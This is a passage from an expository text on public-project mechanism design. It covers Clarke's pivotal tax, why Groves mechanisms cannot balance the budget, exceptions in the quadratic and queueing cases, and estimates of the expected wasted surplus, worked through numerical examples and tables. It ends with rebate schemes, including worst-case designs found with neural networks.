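4. If the group doesn't build when person i reports zero, the same argument works with the lowest report.
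5. Since nobody is pivotal, the group collects no incentive payments. Any positive rebate would therefore cause a deficit, so all the rebates must be zero. Person i's rebate depends only on the others' reports, which haven't changed, so it is zero whatever person i reports.

Suppose a designer wants to give Bob a rebate when Ann reports +80 and Carol reports −40. If Bob also reported +80, the total would be 120. Removing either Ann or Bob would leave a total of 40, and removing only Carol would leave 160. The group would build in every case, so nobody would owe any tax and the money for Bob's rebate would have to come from outside the group.

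Conversely, if every rebate is zero, people make only incentive payments, which are never negative, so there is no deficit. Nobody gains by abstaining if the group treats an abstention as a report of zero. For anonymous decision rules, pay-only therefore follows from strategy-proofness, no deficit and universal participation. Drexl and Kleiner base their case for voting on this result, since any anonymous rule that collects incentive payments must waste them.

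### Where the zero-rebate result fails

The result no longer holds if the rule ignores one person's report. Suppose Ann and Carol decide without Bob. Their net values add up to 40, so they build. Ann pays a tax of 40 because Carol alone would not have built, and the group gives the money to Bob. The budget balances, and Bob cannot influence what he receives. But the rule is not pay-only, and to make it so, the group would have to leave the 40 as surplus instead of giving it to Bob.

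A group could choose the excluded person by lot, as in the "random chair" mechanism that Hashimoto and Shiozawa study. Everyone then has the same chance of receiving the money. This doesn't contradict the lemma, which covers only deterministic rules.

Drexl and Kleiner also assume that everyone's net value comes from the same range. Equal shares of 100 satisfy this if all values lie between 0 and 300, because every net value then lies between −100 and +200. Unequal shares can violate it. Guo and colleagues give an example of a project costing 100, with shares of 10, 40 and 50 for three people, here called Fay, Gus and Hal. If Gus values the project at 10 and Hal values it at 70, their net values are −30 and +20.

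Fay would have to report a net value below −20 to leave nobody pivotal. But her share is 10 and her value can't be negative, so she can't report less than −10. Clarke's tax therefore collects at least 10 whatever she reports, and the group can promise her a rebate of up to 10 without risking a deficit. The resulting rule beats Clarke's tax but isn't pay-only, because Fay receives money whenever she owes no tax.

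The common range must also include values above and below zero. Drexl and Kleiner let the designer choose what happens when someone abstains, including an outcome meant to punish that person. Suppose everyone's net value is certain to lie between 20 and 80, and the designer announces that a single abstention will cancel the project. The designer could then charge each person 20 on top of their share, making each rebate −20 instead of zero, and nobody would gain by abstaining. The threat would not work on someone with a net value of zero, who would lose nothing from cancellation.

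## Checking whether the budget can balance

Ann pays 50 under Clarke's tax. Bob's and Carol's reports determine this amount, so if the three split the money equally, Bob and Carol gain by making Ann's tax larger.

Bob's true net value is −10. If he reports −40, the total falls from 30 to zero, which is still enough for the group to build, and Ann's tax rises from 50 to 80. Bob's share rises from 16.67 to 26.67, so he gains 10 by lying. Carol could gain the same 10 by reporting −70 instead of −40. If both lie, the total is −30 and the group gives up a worthwhile project.

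| | All honest | Only Bob lies | Bob and Carol lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported total | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Decision | Build | Build | Do not build |
| Tax collected | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Each person's share | 16.67 | 26.67 | 16.67 |
| Ann's final position | 46.67 | 26.67 | 16.67 |
| Bob's final position | 6.67 | 16.67 | 6.67 |
| Carol's final position | −23.33 | −13.33 | −23.33 |

Splitting Ann's tax between Bob and Carol alone would raise the reward for Bob's lie from 10 to 15. Promising each person a fixed 16.67 would keep everyone honest, because no report could change the amount. But if all three had net values of +40, nobody would be pivotal, so the group would collect no tax but still owe 50.

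Under pay-only rules, no formula can balance the budget, even if each person's rebate depends on all the others' reports. Taxes that are never negative add up to zero only if every tax is zero, and Ann's tax can't always be zero, because it has to be 50 higher when the group builds than when it doesn't. Rules that may pay subsidies need a longer argument.

### What balance requires

In a Groves mechanism, person i's tax is hᵢ − d·S, where S is the total of the others' net values. Each person's net value appears in the totals of the n − 1 other people, so the taxes add up to

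Σtᵢ = Σhᵢ − (n − 1)·W.

Here W is the maximal total value, which is the sum of the net values if that is positive and zero otherwise. The budget balances in every case only if

Σhᵢ = (n − 1)·W for every possible list of reports.

Since hᵢ can't depend on person i's own report, the budget can balance only if (n − 1)·W splits into a sum of n functions, each omitting a different person's report. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) traces this condition to Holmström's 1977 work and shows that it also applies to groups whose members aren't all aware of the same possibilities, where it has to hold at each level of awareness.

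If the group were certain to build, the split would be easy, because W would be the sum of the net values and setting each hᵢ to the total of the others' net values would make every tax zero. The difficulty arises at the point where the decision switches between building and not building, because everyone's report helps determine when that happens.

### The proof for a yes-or-no project

The proof compares a few cases that can't all balance at once:

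1. Let each person's net value be either 1 (high) or −(n − 1) (low), and list all the combinations.
2. Give a combination a plus sign if it has an even number of low values and a minus sign if it has an odd number. For any function of the reports, the alternating sum adds up its values over all the combinations, using these signs.
3. Arrange the combinations in pairs that differ only in person i's report. The two members of a pair have the same hᵢ but opposite signs, so they cancel. The alternating sum of hᵢ is therefore zero for every person, and so is that of Σhᵢ.
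4. If everyone's value is high, W is n. If anyone's is low, the others can at most bring the total up to zero, so W is zero. The alternating sum of W is therefore n.
5. Balance would require the alternating sum of (n − 1)·W to be zero, but it is n(n − 1). No choice of the hᵢ can balance the budget in all these cases.

The table applies this to three people, with the values scaled up to +40 and −80.

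| Number of low values | Combinations | Sign | Total net value | W | Surplus under Clarke's tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | + | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | − | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 3 | + | −120 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | − | −240 | 0 | 0 |

The proof also gives a minimum size for the imbalance. Under every Groves mechanism, the alternating sum of the total tax in this example is −2 × 120 = −240. A Groves mechanism that never runs a deficit must therefore collect at least 240 over the four combinations with a minus sign, so it collects at least 60 in at least one of them. Clarke's tax collects 80 in three of them. A group can return part of the surplus through well-chosen rebates, but it cannot return all of it in every case.

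The proof uses only two values per person, but it covers every efficient, strategy-proof rule only if net values can lie anywhere in an interval. Otherwise, rules other than Groves mechanisms may also be efficient and strategy-proof. The interval can be very narrow as long as it extends on both sides of zero, because the same proof works with values such as 0.40 and −0.80. A designer therefore can't avoid the result by ruling out extreme values.

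### Who proved it

*A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin 1980) cites three different proofs that no Groves mechanism always balances the budget. Leonid Hurwicz presented one at a conference in Toronto in 1975, Mark Walker circulated another as a discussion paper in 1976, and Green and Laffont published a third in French in 1977. Walker's proof appeared in a journal as *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism* (Walker 1980). *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* (Yi, Wang and Li 2018) credits the cancelling step to Walker's article and to a 2002 book by Danilov and Sotskov.

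Later writers often credit the impossibility to Green and Laffont alone. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016), for example, says that their 1979 book was the first to show it, which overlooks the earlier proofs. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) attributes to them a version that also requires individual rationality, meaning that no one would rather stay out. For a yes-or-no project, exact balance is impossible even without that requirement, which the proof above doesn't use.

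### Choosing a quantity instead

When a group must decide how much of a public good to provide, the budget can occasionally balance. Laffont and Maskin study this problem with calculus. Person i's net value for a quantity K is vᵢ(K, θᵢ), where the designer knows the function but only person i knows the number θᵢ. The efficient quantity, K*, depends on everyone's θ.

If a slightly higher report increases the quantity, the person's tax must rise by exactly what the extra quantity is worth to them, or a small lie would pay. The tax therefore has to rise with the report at the rate (∂vᵢ/∂K)·(∂K*/∂θᵢ). Laffont and Maskin prove that a balanced rule exists exactly when

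Σᵢ ∂ⁿ⁻¹/∂θ₋ᵢ [(∂vᵢ/∂K)·(∂K*/∂θᵢ)] = 0 for all possible values of the θs.

The symbol ∂ⁿ⁻¹/∂θ₋ᵢ means differentiating once with respect to the θ of each person other than i. The condition assumes the functions are smooth and the efficient quantity is always above zero. It lets a designer check for balance without constructing the taxes first.

An equivalent test that is easier to apply is to differentiate the maximal total value, W, with respect to each person's θ in turn and check whether the final result is always zero. Any function that leaves out one person's θ has a zero derivative with respect to that θ, so it drops out here just as it cancels in the alternating sum.

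### The quadratic exception

The test succeeds when everyone's net value has the quadratic form v = θK − K²/2. A further unit is then worth θ − K, so θ is the quantity that the person would choose at their assigned share of the cost. The efficient quantity is the average of the θs, and the maximal total value is

W = (Σθ)²/2n.

Expanding the square gives only squares of single θs and products of two different θs. With three or more people, each term omits at least one person's θ, so W splits and the budget can balance. With two people, the product θ₁θ₂ involves both, so the budget cannot balance. Laffont and Maskin credit Groves and Loeb with discovering that the budget can balance in the quadratic case when there are three or more people.

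Dan and Eve's path has this form, with preferred lengths of 6 and 2 metres and an efficient length of 4. The surplus of 4 under Clarke's rule is a quarter of the squared difference between 6 and 2. To keep both honest, each person's rebate can depend only on the other's report. Such rebates can't always add up to the surplus, because the formula for the surplus includes the product of their θs.

Suppose a third neighbour, Ivy, joins them. They plan a wider path that costs 18 per metre, so each still pays 6 per metre. At that price Ivy wants 4 metres, and the average preferred length is again 4 metres. With three people, Clarke's tax on each person equals a quarter of the squared difference between that person's preferred length and the average. The group can return all the tax collected by giving each person one twelfth of the squared difference between the other two people's preferred lengths.

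| | Dan | Eve | Ivy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred length in metres, θ | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Clarke's tax | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Rebate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Tax minus rebate | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.33 | 0 |

No one can influence their own rebate, and the rebates match the surplus whatever lengths the three prefer, provided the average is always above zero. But Ivy ends up receiving 1.33, so the rule isn't pay-only.

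The exception requires that the value of a further metre fall at the same rate for everyone and that the designer know that rate. If the rate is private, balance can fail. Laffont and Maskin prove this for the family v = K − θK², in which everyone values the first small amount equally and θ determines how quickly the value of more falls. The maximal total is n²/(4Σθ), and its mixed derivative with respect to all the θs is never zero.

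They name several other families that fail:

- θ log K − K
- θ log K − K²
- θK − K³/3
- a family that combines θK with log K
- a family that combines θe⁻ᴷ with K.

In all these families, W depends only on the sum of the θs. Such a W splits only if it is a polynomial in that sum with no power higher than n − 1, because a higher power produces terms that include everyone's θ. For θK − K³/3, for example, W is proportional to the sum to the power 1.5, which isn't a polynomial, so W doesn't split.

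Liu and Tian (1999), in *A characterization of the existence of optimal dominant strategy mechanisms*, found new families of valuations that allow balance, all obtained by solving polynomials of order less than n − 1. This disproved Laffont and Maskin's conjecture that the quadratic case was the only one that allows balance, apart from trivial cases such as a group whose members all prefer the same known quantity. One of the new valuations, v = θK − ⅔K^(3/2), gives W = (Σθ)³/3n², whose terms involve at most three people, so only groups of four or more with such preferences can balance their budget.

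Larger groups therefore have more exceptions. For two people, Laffont and Maskin show that the budget cannot balance for any smooth family in which a small change in either person's report always changes the quantity, except in an unlikely case where the curvature of the total value is zero.

The budget can balance in queueing problems for the same reason as in the quadratic case. Suppose three people each need a machine for an hour, and waiting costs them 3, 2 and 1 per hour. The efficient order serves the people with the highest waiting costs first. In each pair, the person with the lower cost waits an hour for the other, so the total cost is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Each term depends on only two people's costs, so with three or more people the total splits into parts that each leave out at least one person's cost.

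*Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* cites a 1996 paper in which Suijs found balanced Groves mechanisms for sequencing, a generalisation of queueing where jobs can take different amounts of time. In *Balanced VCG mechanisms for sequencing problems*, Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami (2023) extend a balanced rule for queues to sequencing. Unlike the queueing rule, theirs can treat two identical people differently.

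### How often balance fails

The impossibility proof shows only that the budget fails to balance in at least one case. Walker's article shows that, in a broad class of problems, any strategy-proof rule gives a nonoptimal outcome "virtually everywhere". An outcome is optimal here if no one could gain without someone else losing, so wasting money counts as a failure, just as a wrong decision does.

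Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extend this to economies in which people trade private goods. They consider strategy-proof rules that are continuous, meaning that a small change in preferences changes the outcome only slightly, and require that the participants can't be separated into groups with no possible conflict of interest between them. They prove that the outcome is then nonoptimal on an "open dense set" of preferences. This means that preferences with nonoptimal outcomes exist arbitrarily close to any preferences with an optimal one, and that a small enough change in preferences never makes a nonoptimal outcome optimal.

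For example, when only Dan and Eve share the path, Clarke's rule leaves no surplus if they want exactly the same length, but any difference produces one. The three-person quadratic rule always balances the budget because the designer has excluded all other kinds of preferences in advance.

On a yes-or-no project, Clarke's tax doesn't waste money "virtually everywhere". If Ann, Bob and Carol each had a net value of +40, the group would build, nobody would be pivotal and no money would be wasted. The same would be true if their values were slightly different. Hurwicz and Walker's theorem doesn't apply to such a project because the decision jumps from not building to building. How much money the tax wastes depends on how often somebody is pivotal.

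### Asking for less than exact balance

A group that can't balance its budget exactly might try to limit the surplus to an amount it can afford to lose. In the example with values of +40 and −80, a rule without deficits had to leave a surplus of at least 60 in some case. If all the values were ten times as large, that minimum would be 600. Yi and Li proved in 2016 that when values have no upper limit, no efficient, strategy-proof rule can keep the surplus below a fixed amount.

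Letting the limit rise with the benefits doesn't help either, even though a group that gains more can afford to lose more. Yi and colleagues let the limit be any function of what the chosen option is worth to each person, and find that the surplus still exceeds it in some cases. In their proof, each person's net value is either r or −nr, so one low value is enough to stop the project. Everyone then gets zero from the decision, so the limit is the same whenever the project is stopped, however large r is. But with three people, the surplus must reach at least 1.5r in one of these cases, so a large enough r breaks any limit.

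Yi and colleagues state that the impossibility remains even if outsiders cover deficits up to a fixed amount plus a multiple of the group's gain, as long as the multiple is less than n − 1. The limit is n − 1 because the Groves mechanism that sets every hᵢ to zero never leaves a surplus, and its deficit is exactly n − 1 times the gain.

This result depends on counting an unbuilt project as worth zero to everyone. Yi and colleagues point out that if every option is worth zero or more to everyone, the surplus under Clarke's tax can't exceed the total value of the chosen option. A yes-or-no project meets this condition if avoiding a loss counts as a benefit. Carol then gets 40 if the group doesn't build and zero if it does, while Ann gets 80 if it builds. The group builds, so the surplus can't exceed Ann's 80, and it is 50. Clarke's tax can therefore waste a lot compared with the group's net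 gain, but never more than the winning side gains from the decision.

A group could also keep exact balance and give up the efficient decision. In *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, Nath and Sandholm (2016) study rules that use no lottery and don't favour any option because of its name. They assume that each person's value for each option lies within a known range, and show that every strategy-proof, balanced rule of this kind leaves at least one person's values out of the decision. They call such a person a "sink", because the group can hand this person the money that the others pay.

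Their proof uses the fact that such a rule must choose the option with the highest weighted total of reported values. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the theorem behind this fact, which Kevin Roberts proved for three or more options. If everyone's weight were above zero, some combinations of values would unbalance the budget, so at least one person must have a weight of zero. With only two options, a group can take everyone into account by holding a majority vote without taxes, though the vote may go against the efficient decision.

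Groups with access to credit or a reserve fund may need only to avoid a deficit on average. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) considers a public good whose designer requires honest reports and the efficient decision. If people agree to take part before they learn their own values, and the expected total value exceeds the cost, the designer can cover the expected deficit with participation charges, even under the least favourable relationship between people's values. Individual projects can still run short, so someone has to cover the gap until other projects bring in a surplus. A group that needs exact balance every time can still reach the efficient decision if it requires only that honesty be best on average over what the others might report.

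## Estimating how much money the tax will waste

Clarke's tax leaves a surplus whenever someone is pivotal. A group can't know in advance how much money it will lose to this surplus, but it can forecast the average loss if it knows roughly how widely people's values differ.

### A formula for the expected surplus

Suppose people's net values are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. Let g(n) be the expected gain from the efficient decision among n people. This is the average of W, the larger of the total net value and zero. The expected surplus follows in four steps:

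1. Clarke's tax charges person i the amount the others would get by deciding without person i, minus what they get from the actual decision.
2. The others form a group of n − 1 people, so on their own they would get g(n − 1) on average. Adding this up for all n people gives n·g(n − 1).
3. Adding up what "the others" get from the actual decision counts each person's benefit n − 1 times. The average of that sum is (n − 1)·g(n).
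4. The expected surplus is therefore n·g(n − 1) − (n − 1)·g(n).

Suppose two people's net values are each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. One person deciding alone would gain 1/4 on average, because the net value is positive half the time and averages 1/2 when it is. The two people's total is also positive half the time and averages 2/3 when it is, so their expected gain is 1/3. The expected tax is 2 × 1/4 − 1/3 = 1/6, which is half the gain. Drexl and Kleiner use the same example on a scale three times as large, and find that the pair would keep more than they do under the tax if they built only when both voted in favour.

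A designer can make a similar forecast for Ann, Bob and Carol. If all values between 0 and 300 are equally likely and each share is 100, then g(2) is 114.81 and g(3) is 162.50. The expected tax is 3 × 114.81 − 2 × 162.50 = 19.44, or 12% of the expected gain. Ann's tax of 50 is well above this average because the decision was close, with a total net value of only 30.

If g(n) is hard to calculate, the designer can draw many random sets of net values on a computer and average the taxes. Hashimoto and Shiozawa used this kind of simulation to compare mechanisms in groups of three to ten.

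### The claim that large groups can ignore the surplus

Tideman and Tullock argued that the surplus is too small to matter in a large group, because the Clarke taxes add up to about as much as one voter's ordinary taxes. They estimated that if US citizens voted on the annual federal budget, the Clarke taxes would total about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person.

Their argument concerns how much of a public good to buy. Suppose N voters buy Q units at $1 each:

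1. A voter's Clarke tax depends on the gap between their share of the price and what one more unit is worth to them. A wider gap moves the quantity further and also makes each unit of that change costlier to the others, so the tax rises with the square of the gap. With a typical response of demand to price, it is roughly Q times the squared gap.
2. An average share of the price is 1/N of a dollar. Tideman and Tullock thought it implausible that the squared gap would average more than 1/N².
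3. The typical tax is then Q/N², and N such taxes add up to Q/N, which is one voter's share of the cost.

Dan and Eve's path fits this pattern. They paid a surplus of 4 on a path costing 48. Suppose instead that 100 people share a path, half with Dan's preferences and half with Eve's, and that it costs 600 per metre, so each person still pays 6 per metre. The efficient length is still 4 metres and the path costs 2,400, but the surplus is only 2.02, less than a tenth of one person's share of 24.

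*Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax* (Sinn, 1986) proves a more general version. Sinn measures waste as the tax's share of total spending on the good. This share goes to zero even if people become more unequal as the group grows, as long as the relative spread of their cost shares, and of what a further unit is worth to them, grows more slowly than √n. Sinn also assumes that demand does not respond too sharply to price and that no one person would pay for the efficient quantity alone.

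For yes-or-no decisions, Tideman and Tullock offered less of an argument. They wrote that with many voters, probably no single vote would change the outcome, so usually nobody would owe any tax. This is true, but it doesn't show how much the group loses on average.

### Close decisions

Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*, calculated the expected total tax for a yes-or-no project. They treated people's net values as independent draws from a fixed distribution, reasoning that a government will use the tax for many similar projects and cares about the long run. If the distribution has a mean of zero, a single peak at zero and a finite standard deviation σ, the expected total tax is about 0.2σ√n when the number of people, n, is large. The total therefore rises as the group grows, although the tax per person falls. They left open what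 happens under other distributions with a mean of zero.

The result comes from the chance of a near tie:

1. A person with net value v pays only if the others' total, x, has the opposite sign and is smaller in size than v. The payment is then the size of x.
2. In a large group, x is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ√n. Its probability density near zero is about 1/(σ√(2πn)).
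3. This density barely changes between zero and the size of v, so the person's expected payment is v²/2 times the density.
4. The average of v² is σ². Each person therefore pays σ/(2√(2πn)) on average, and all n together pay σ√n/(2√(2π)).
5. The expected gain is the average of the positive part of a normal distribution, σ√n/√(2π). The tax is half of this.

If the net values are normally distributed, g(n) is exactly σ√n/√(2π). The formula for the expected surplus then gives σ[n√(n − 1) − (n − 1)√n]/√(2π), which matches what Green and colleagues found by integrating directly.

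The next table extends the two-person example, with net values spread evenly between −1 and 1, to larger groups.

| People | Expected gain | Expected tax | Tax as share of gain | Tax per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 50% | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.188 | 46% | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.360 | 49% | 0.036 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 50% | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 50% | 0.001 |

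These averages combine many decisions with no tax and a few with a large one. Someone can be pivotal only if the total net value is within 1 of zero. In a group of 100, this happens about 14% of the time, and the tax then averages about 8. In a group of 10,000, it happens about 1.4% of the time, and the tax then averages about 830. Yet whenever anyone pays, the right decision is worth at most 1 more to the group than the wrong one.

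So Tideman and Tullock were right that a large group would usually collect no tax, but a group that decided many such projects would still lose about half of the gains from its efficient decisions. Another objection to the large-group argument, from Drexl and Kleiner, is that the best voting rule also comes close to the ideal outcome in large groups, often with a smaller loss.

### The largest possible surplus

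Green and colleagues also show that the total tax never exceeds half the sum of the sizes of the net values. It reaches this limit when the net values sum to zero. When Bob exaggerated his loss in the earlier example, the reports were +80, −40 and −40, and Ann's tax of 80 was half of 160, the sum of their sizes.

In an exact tie like this, the Groves mechanism that sets every hᵢ to zero breaks even, so Clarke's tax isn't always closer to a balanced budget. But it is far closer on average. For the group of 100 in the table, Clarke's tax has an expected surplus of 1.15, while setting every hᵢ to zero gives an expected deficit of (n − 1)·g(n), or 228.

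Hashimoto and Shiozawa prove that repeatedly copying certain groups makes the waste grow without limit. For example, the values of 100 people at +80 and 200 people at −40 still sum to zero. Each of the 100 supporters then pays 80, for a total of 8,000, and the tax per head is the same as for the original three people. But this growth requires an exact tie. With the true net values of +80, −10 and −40, three copies of each person raise the total to 90, so nobody is pivotal.

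*Maximal surplus from the pivotal mechanism* (Deb and Seo, 1998) gives an exact formula for the largest surplus that Clarke's tax can produce on a yes-or-no project. Calculating this worst case requires no assumption about how likely different values are, but the result can be far from the average surplus. If ten people's net values lie between −1 and 1, the largest surplus is 5, which occurs when five people have a value of 1 and five have a value of −1. The average surplus in the table is 0.36.

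### When the average is clearly above or below zero

Suppose the mean net value is μ instead of zero. The others' total is then centred near nμ, while its standard deviation grows only as √n, so a near tie becomes less and less likely. In step 2 of the derivation, the density near zero is multiplied by e^(−nμ²/2σ²). As long as μ is small compared with σ, the expected total tax is roughly

σ√n/(2√(2π)) · e^(−nμ²/2σ²).

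The square root dominates in small groups and the exponential in large ones, so the total rises at first, peaks at about (σ/μ)² people and then falls rapidly. Green and colleagues' computer calculations show the same rise and fall for normal distributions with means of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. For a mean of 0.1, the approximation gives a peak at about 100 people.

If all values between 0 and 300 are equally likely and each person's share is 100, the mean net value is 50 and the standard deviation is 86.6. Average waste then peaks at three people, the size of Ann, Bob and Carol's group. The next table gives the exact averages for larger groups, with the project's cost rising so that each share stays at 100.

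| People | Expected gain | Expected tax | Tax as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 162.5 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 10 | 503.4 | 10.5 | 2.1% |
| 30 | 1,500.1 | 0.58 | 0.04% |

Drexl and Kleiner prove that the expected total tax goes to zero as the number of people, n, grows, whenever the mean net value isn't zero. Nobody pays more than the size of their own net value, so the total tax can't exceed n times the largest possible net value. Anyone pays only if the others' total net value is far from its expected value, and the chance of this shrinks faster than n grows.

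If values are independent, the tax wastes the least money when the group has the least need to ask its members for their values. A planner who knows that the mean is positive or negative can almost always tell in advance what a large group should do, so Green and colleagues consider a mean of zero the most important case in practice.

### When nobody knows the average

A decision can be uncertain even when it isn't close. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, considers people whose values all depend on a common shock that nobody observes. For example, how much each resident values a new subway line might depend on how fast the city will grow. Given the shock, people's values are independent of one another. Even in a large population, nobody can predict the average value, so the group has good reason to ask people what the project is worth to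 them.

Hellwig measures waste by the probability that Clarke's tax leaves any surplus and by the expected surplus per head, and proves that both go to zero as the group grows. If the shock puts the average net value above or below zero, the total is so far from zero in a large group that no single person can reverse the decision. If the average is exactly zero, random differences between people still make it unlikely that the total will be close enough to zero for one person to reverse the decision.

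Neither measure limits the expected total tax. In the earlier example with a mean of zero, both shrink as the group grows, even though the total tax keeps rising. But the total tax stops rising if the shock can put the average net value anywhere in a range around zero. The group's total net value then varies over a range proportional to n, so the chance of a near tie falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, which offsets the growing number of people who might have to pay. The expected total tax approaches f·σ²/2, where f is the probability density of the average at zero and σ is the standard deviation of people's net values around that average.

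Suppose the average net value is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and each person's net value is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 of that average. Then f is 1 and σ² is 1/3, so the expected tax is about 1/6 whether the group has 100 people or 10,000. The expected gain rises from about 12.7 to about 1,250, so the share lost to the tax falls from 1.3% to about 0.01%.

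## Returning the surplus without spoiling incentives

A group can return part of Clarke's surplus to its members if nobody's report affects their own rebate. The rebates must also never exceed the tax collected, or the group would need outside money. Martin Bailey in 1997 and Ruggiero Cavallo in 2006 proposed a procedure that meets both conditions:

1. Hold the others' reports fixed and work out the total tax for every report that person i could make.
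2. Find the smallest of these totals.
3. Give person i a rebate of 1/n of that amount, where n is the number of people.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for everyone else.

Person i can't change the smallest total, because it is the minimum over all the reports they could make. It also can't exceed the tax collected, because person i's actual report is one of the reports in step 1. So each of the n people gets at most 1/n of the tax, and the group never runs a deficit. Guo and colleagues show that the same procedure works on any strategy-proof rule that never runs a deficit, and that it never leaves anyone worse off than under the original rule.

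The procedure works well in auctions. If Ann, Bob and Carol bid 180, 90 and 60 for a single object, Ann wins and pays 90. Whatever Ann bids, the second-highest bid is at least 60, so her rebate is a third of that, or 20. Bob's rebate is also 20. Carol's is 30, because the second-highest bid is at least 90 whatever she bids. In total, the three get back 70 of the 90.

### Why equal shares leave nothing to return

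The same procedure returns nothing for the public project. Bob's and Carol's net values add up to −50. If Ann reported that the project was worth nothing to her, the total would be −150 and nobody would be pivotal. The smallest possible revenue is therefore zero, and so is Ann's rebate. For Bob, the others' net values add up to +40. If he reported a value of 300, the group would build and again nobody would be pivotal. The same is true if Carol reported 300, so neither Bob nor Carol gets a rebate.

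Guo and colleagues prove that this always happens when cost shares are equal and values can lie anywhere between zero and the project's cost. A report of zero removes all the taxes if the others' total is negative, and a report equal to the full cost removes them otherwise.

Guo and colleagues also prove that no Groves mechanism that never runs a deficit leaves the group at least as well off as Clarke's tax does in every case and better off in some. The theorem compares the group's total, so it also rules out schemes that charge some people more to give others a larger rebate. Unlike the zero-rebate lemma, it doesn't require universal participation.

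To see how the proof works for Ann's group of three, suppose a rule calculates each person's rebate from the other two people's values, using the same formula, r. If the group is never worse off than under Clarke's tax, the three rebates can't total less than zero. When Clarke's tax collects nothing, they can't total more than zero either, so they must total zero.

1. If all three values are 0, nobody is pivotal. Each person sees two zeros, so 3·r(0, 0) = 0 and r(0, 0) is zero.
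2. If the values are 0, 0 and 90, again nobody is pivotal. Two people see 0 and 90, and the third sees two zeros, so 2·r(0, 90) + r(0, 0) = 0. Therefore r(0, 90) is zero, and so is r(0, 60) by the same argument.
3. If the values are 0, 90 and 60, nobody is pivotal, so r(90, 60) + r(0, 60) + r(0, 90) = 0. The last two terms are zero, so r(90, 60) is zero too.

The other two values are 90 and 60, so Ann gets no rebate whatever her own value is. When the others' net total is zero or more, the same proof works, starting from three values of 300 instead of three zeros.

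Rules that use a different formula for each person can't beat Clarke's tax either. If one did, averaging it over every way of swapping the people's roles would give a single-formula rule that also beat it, and the proof has just ruled that out.

### What unequal shares change

When cost shares are unequal, some groups can find a Groves mechanism that never runs a deficit, never leaves them worse off than Clarke's tax and sometimes leaves them better off. One example is the project for Fay, Gus and Hal, which costs 100. Their shares are 10, 40 and 50, and Gus values the project at 10 and Hal at 70. The table gives the Clarke taxes for different reports by Fay.

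| Fay's reported value | Decision | Fay's tax | Gus's tax | Hal's tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Do not build | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | Do not build | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | Build | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 | Build | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 or more | Build | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Whatever Fay reports, the total tax never falls below 10. If she reports a low value, Gus is pivotal because Fay and Hal would have built without him. If she reports a high value, she is pivotal. The Bailey-Cavallo procedure therefore gives her a rebate of 3.33, a third of this minimum. The group could also choose Fay in advance as the only person to get a rebate and give her the whole 10.

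Either way, Fay sometimes receives a subsidy. Among pay-only Groves mechanisms, Clarke's tax remains the best for everyone, even with unequal shares.

### Designing for the worst case

A group with equal shares can still reduce its largest possible loss if it accepts larger losses in other cases. Researchers usually measure a rule by the share of achievable welfare it guarantees. Achievable welfare is the project's total value or its cost, whichever is larger, because a group that doesn't build keeps its money. For Ann, Bob and Carol it is 330. Clarke's tax takes 50 of this and leaves 280, or 85%.

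This measure makes every rule look better, because it counts the 300 that the group could have kept anyway. The project's net gain is only 30, so the group loses more from the tax of 50 than it gains from the project.

Clarke's tax guarantees a group of n people only 1/n of the achievable welfare. In the worst case for three people, one values the project at the full 300 and the others at nothing. The group builds the project, but the supporter pays a tax of 200, which leaves a welfare of 100 out of a possible 300.

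Victor Naroditskiy and co-authors began the search for better guarantees in 2012. They derived an upper limit for each group size, conjectured that some rule reaches it, and found such a rule for three people. Progress was slow for larger groups. A rule from 2016 guarantees a share that approaches 0.102 as the group grows, and one from 2019 guarantees (n + 1)/2n for n people, which falls towards one half.

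Later work used neural networks, flexible formulas whose coefficients a computer adjusts by trial and error. Wang, Zuo and Guo (2021), in *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks*, found that training and testing such a formula on random reports isn't enough. One of their rules for ten people seemed to guarantee 90% of welfare on random reports, but it ran deficits of up to six times the achievable welfare when a second network searched for difficult reports.

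*Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Guo, 2023) replaces this search with an exact one. (VCG stands for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.) After each round of training, an optimisation program finds the reports for which the rule misses its targets by the most, and these become training examples. A small extra charge covers any remaining deficit. One rule for ten people guarantees 68.5% by this exact test, but testing it on 10,000 random sets of reports would have given 76.5%.

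The table shows the guaranteed share of achievable welfare.

| People | Clarke's tax | 2019 rule | Guo's 2023 rules | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 58.3% | 71.5% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 55.0% | 69.0% | 88.2% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 52.5% | 54.7% | 83.7% |

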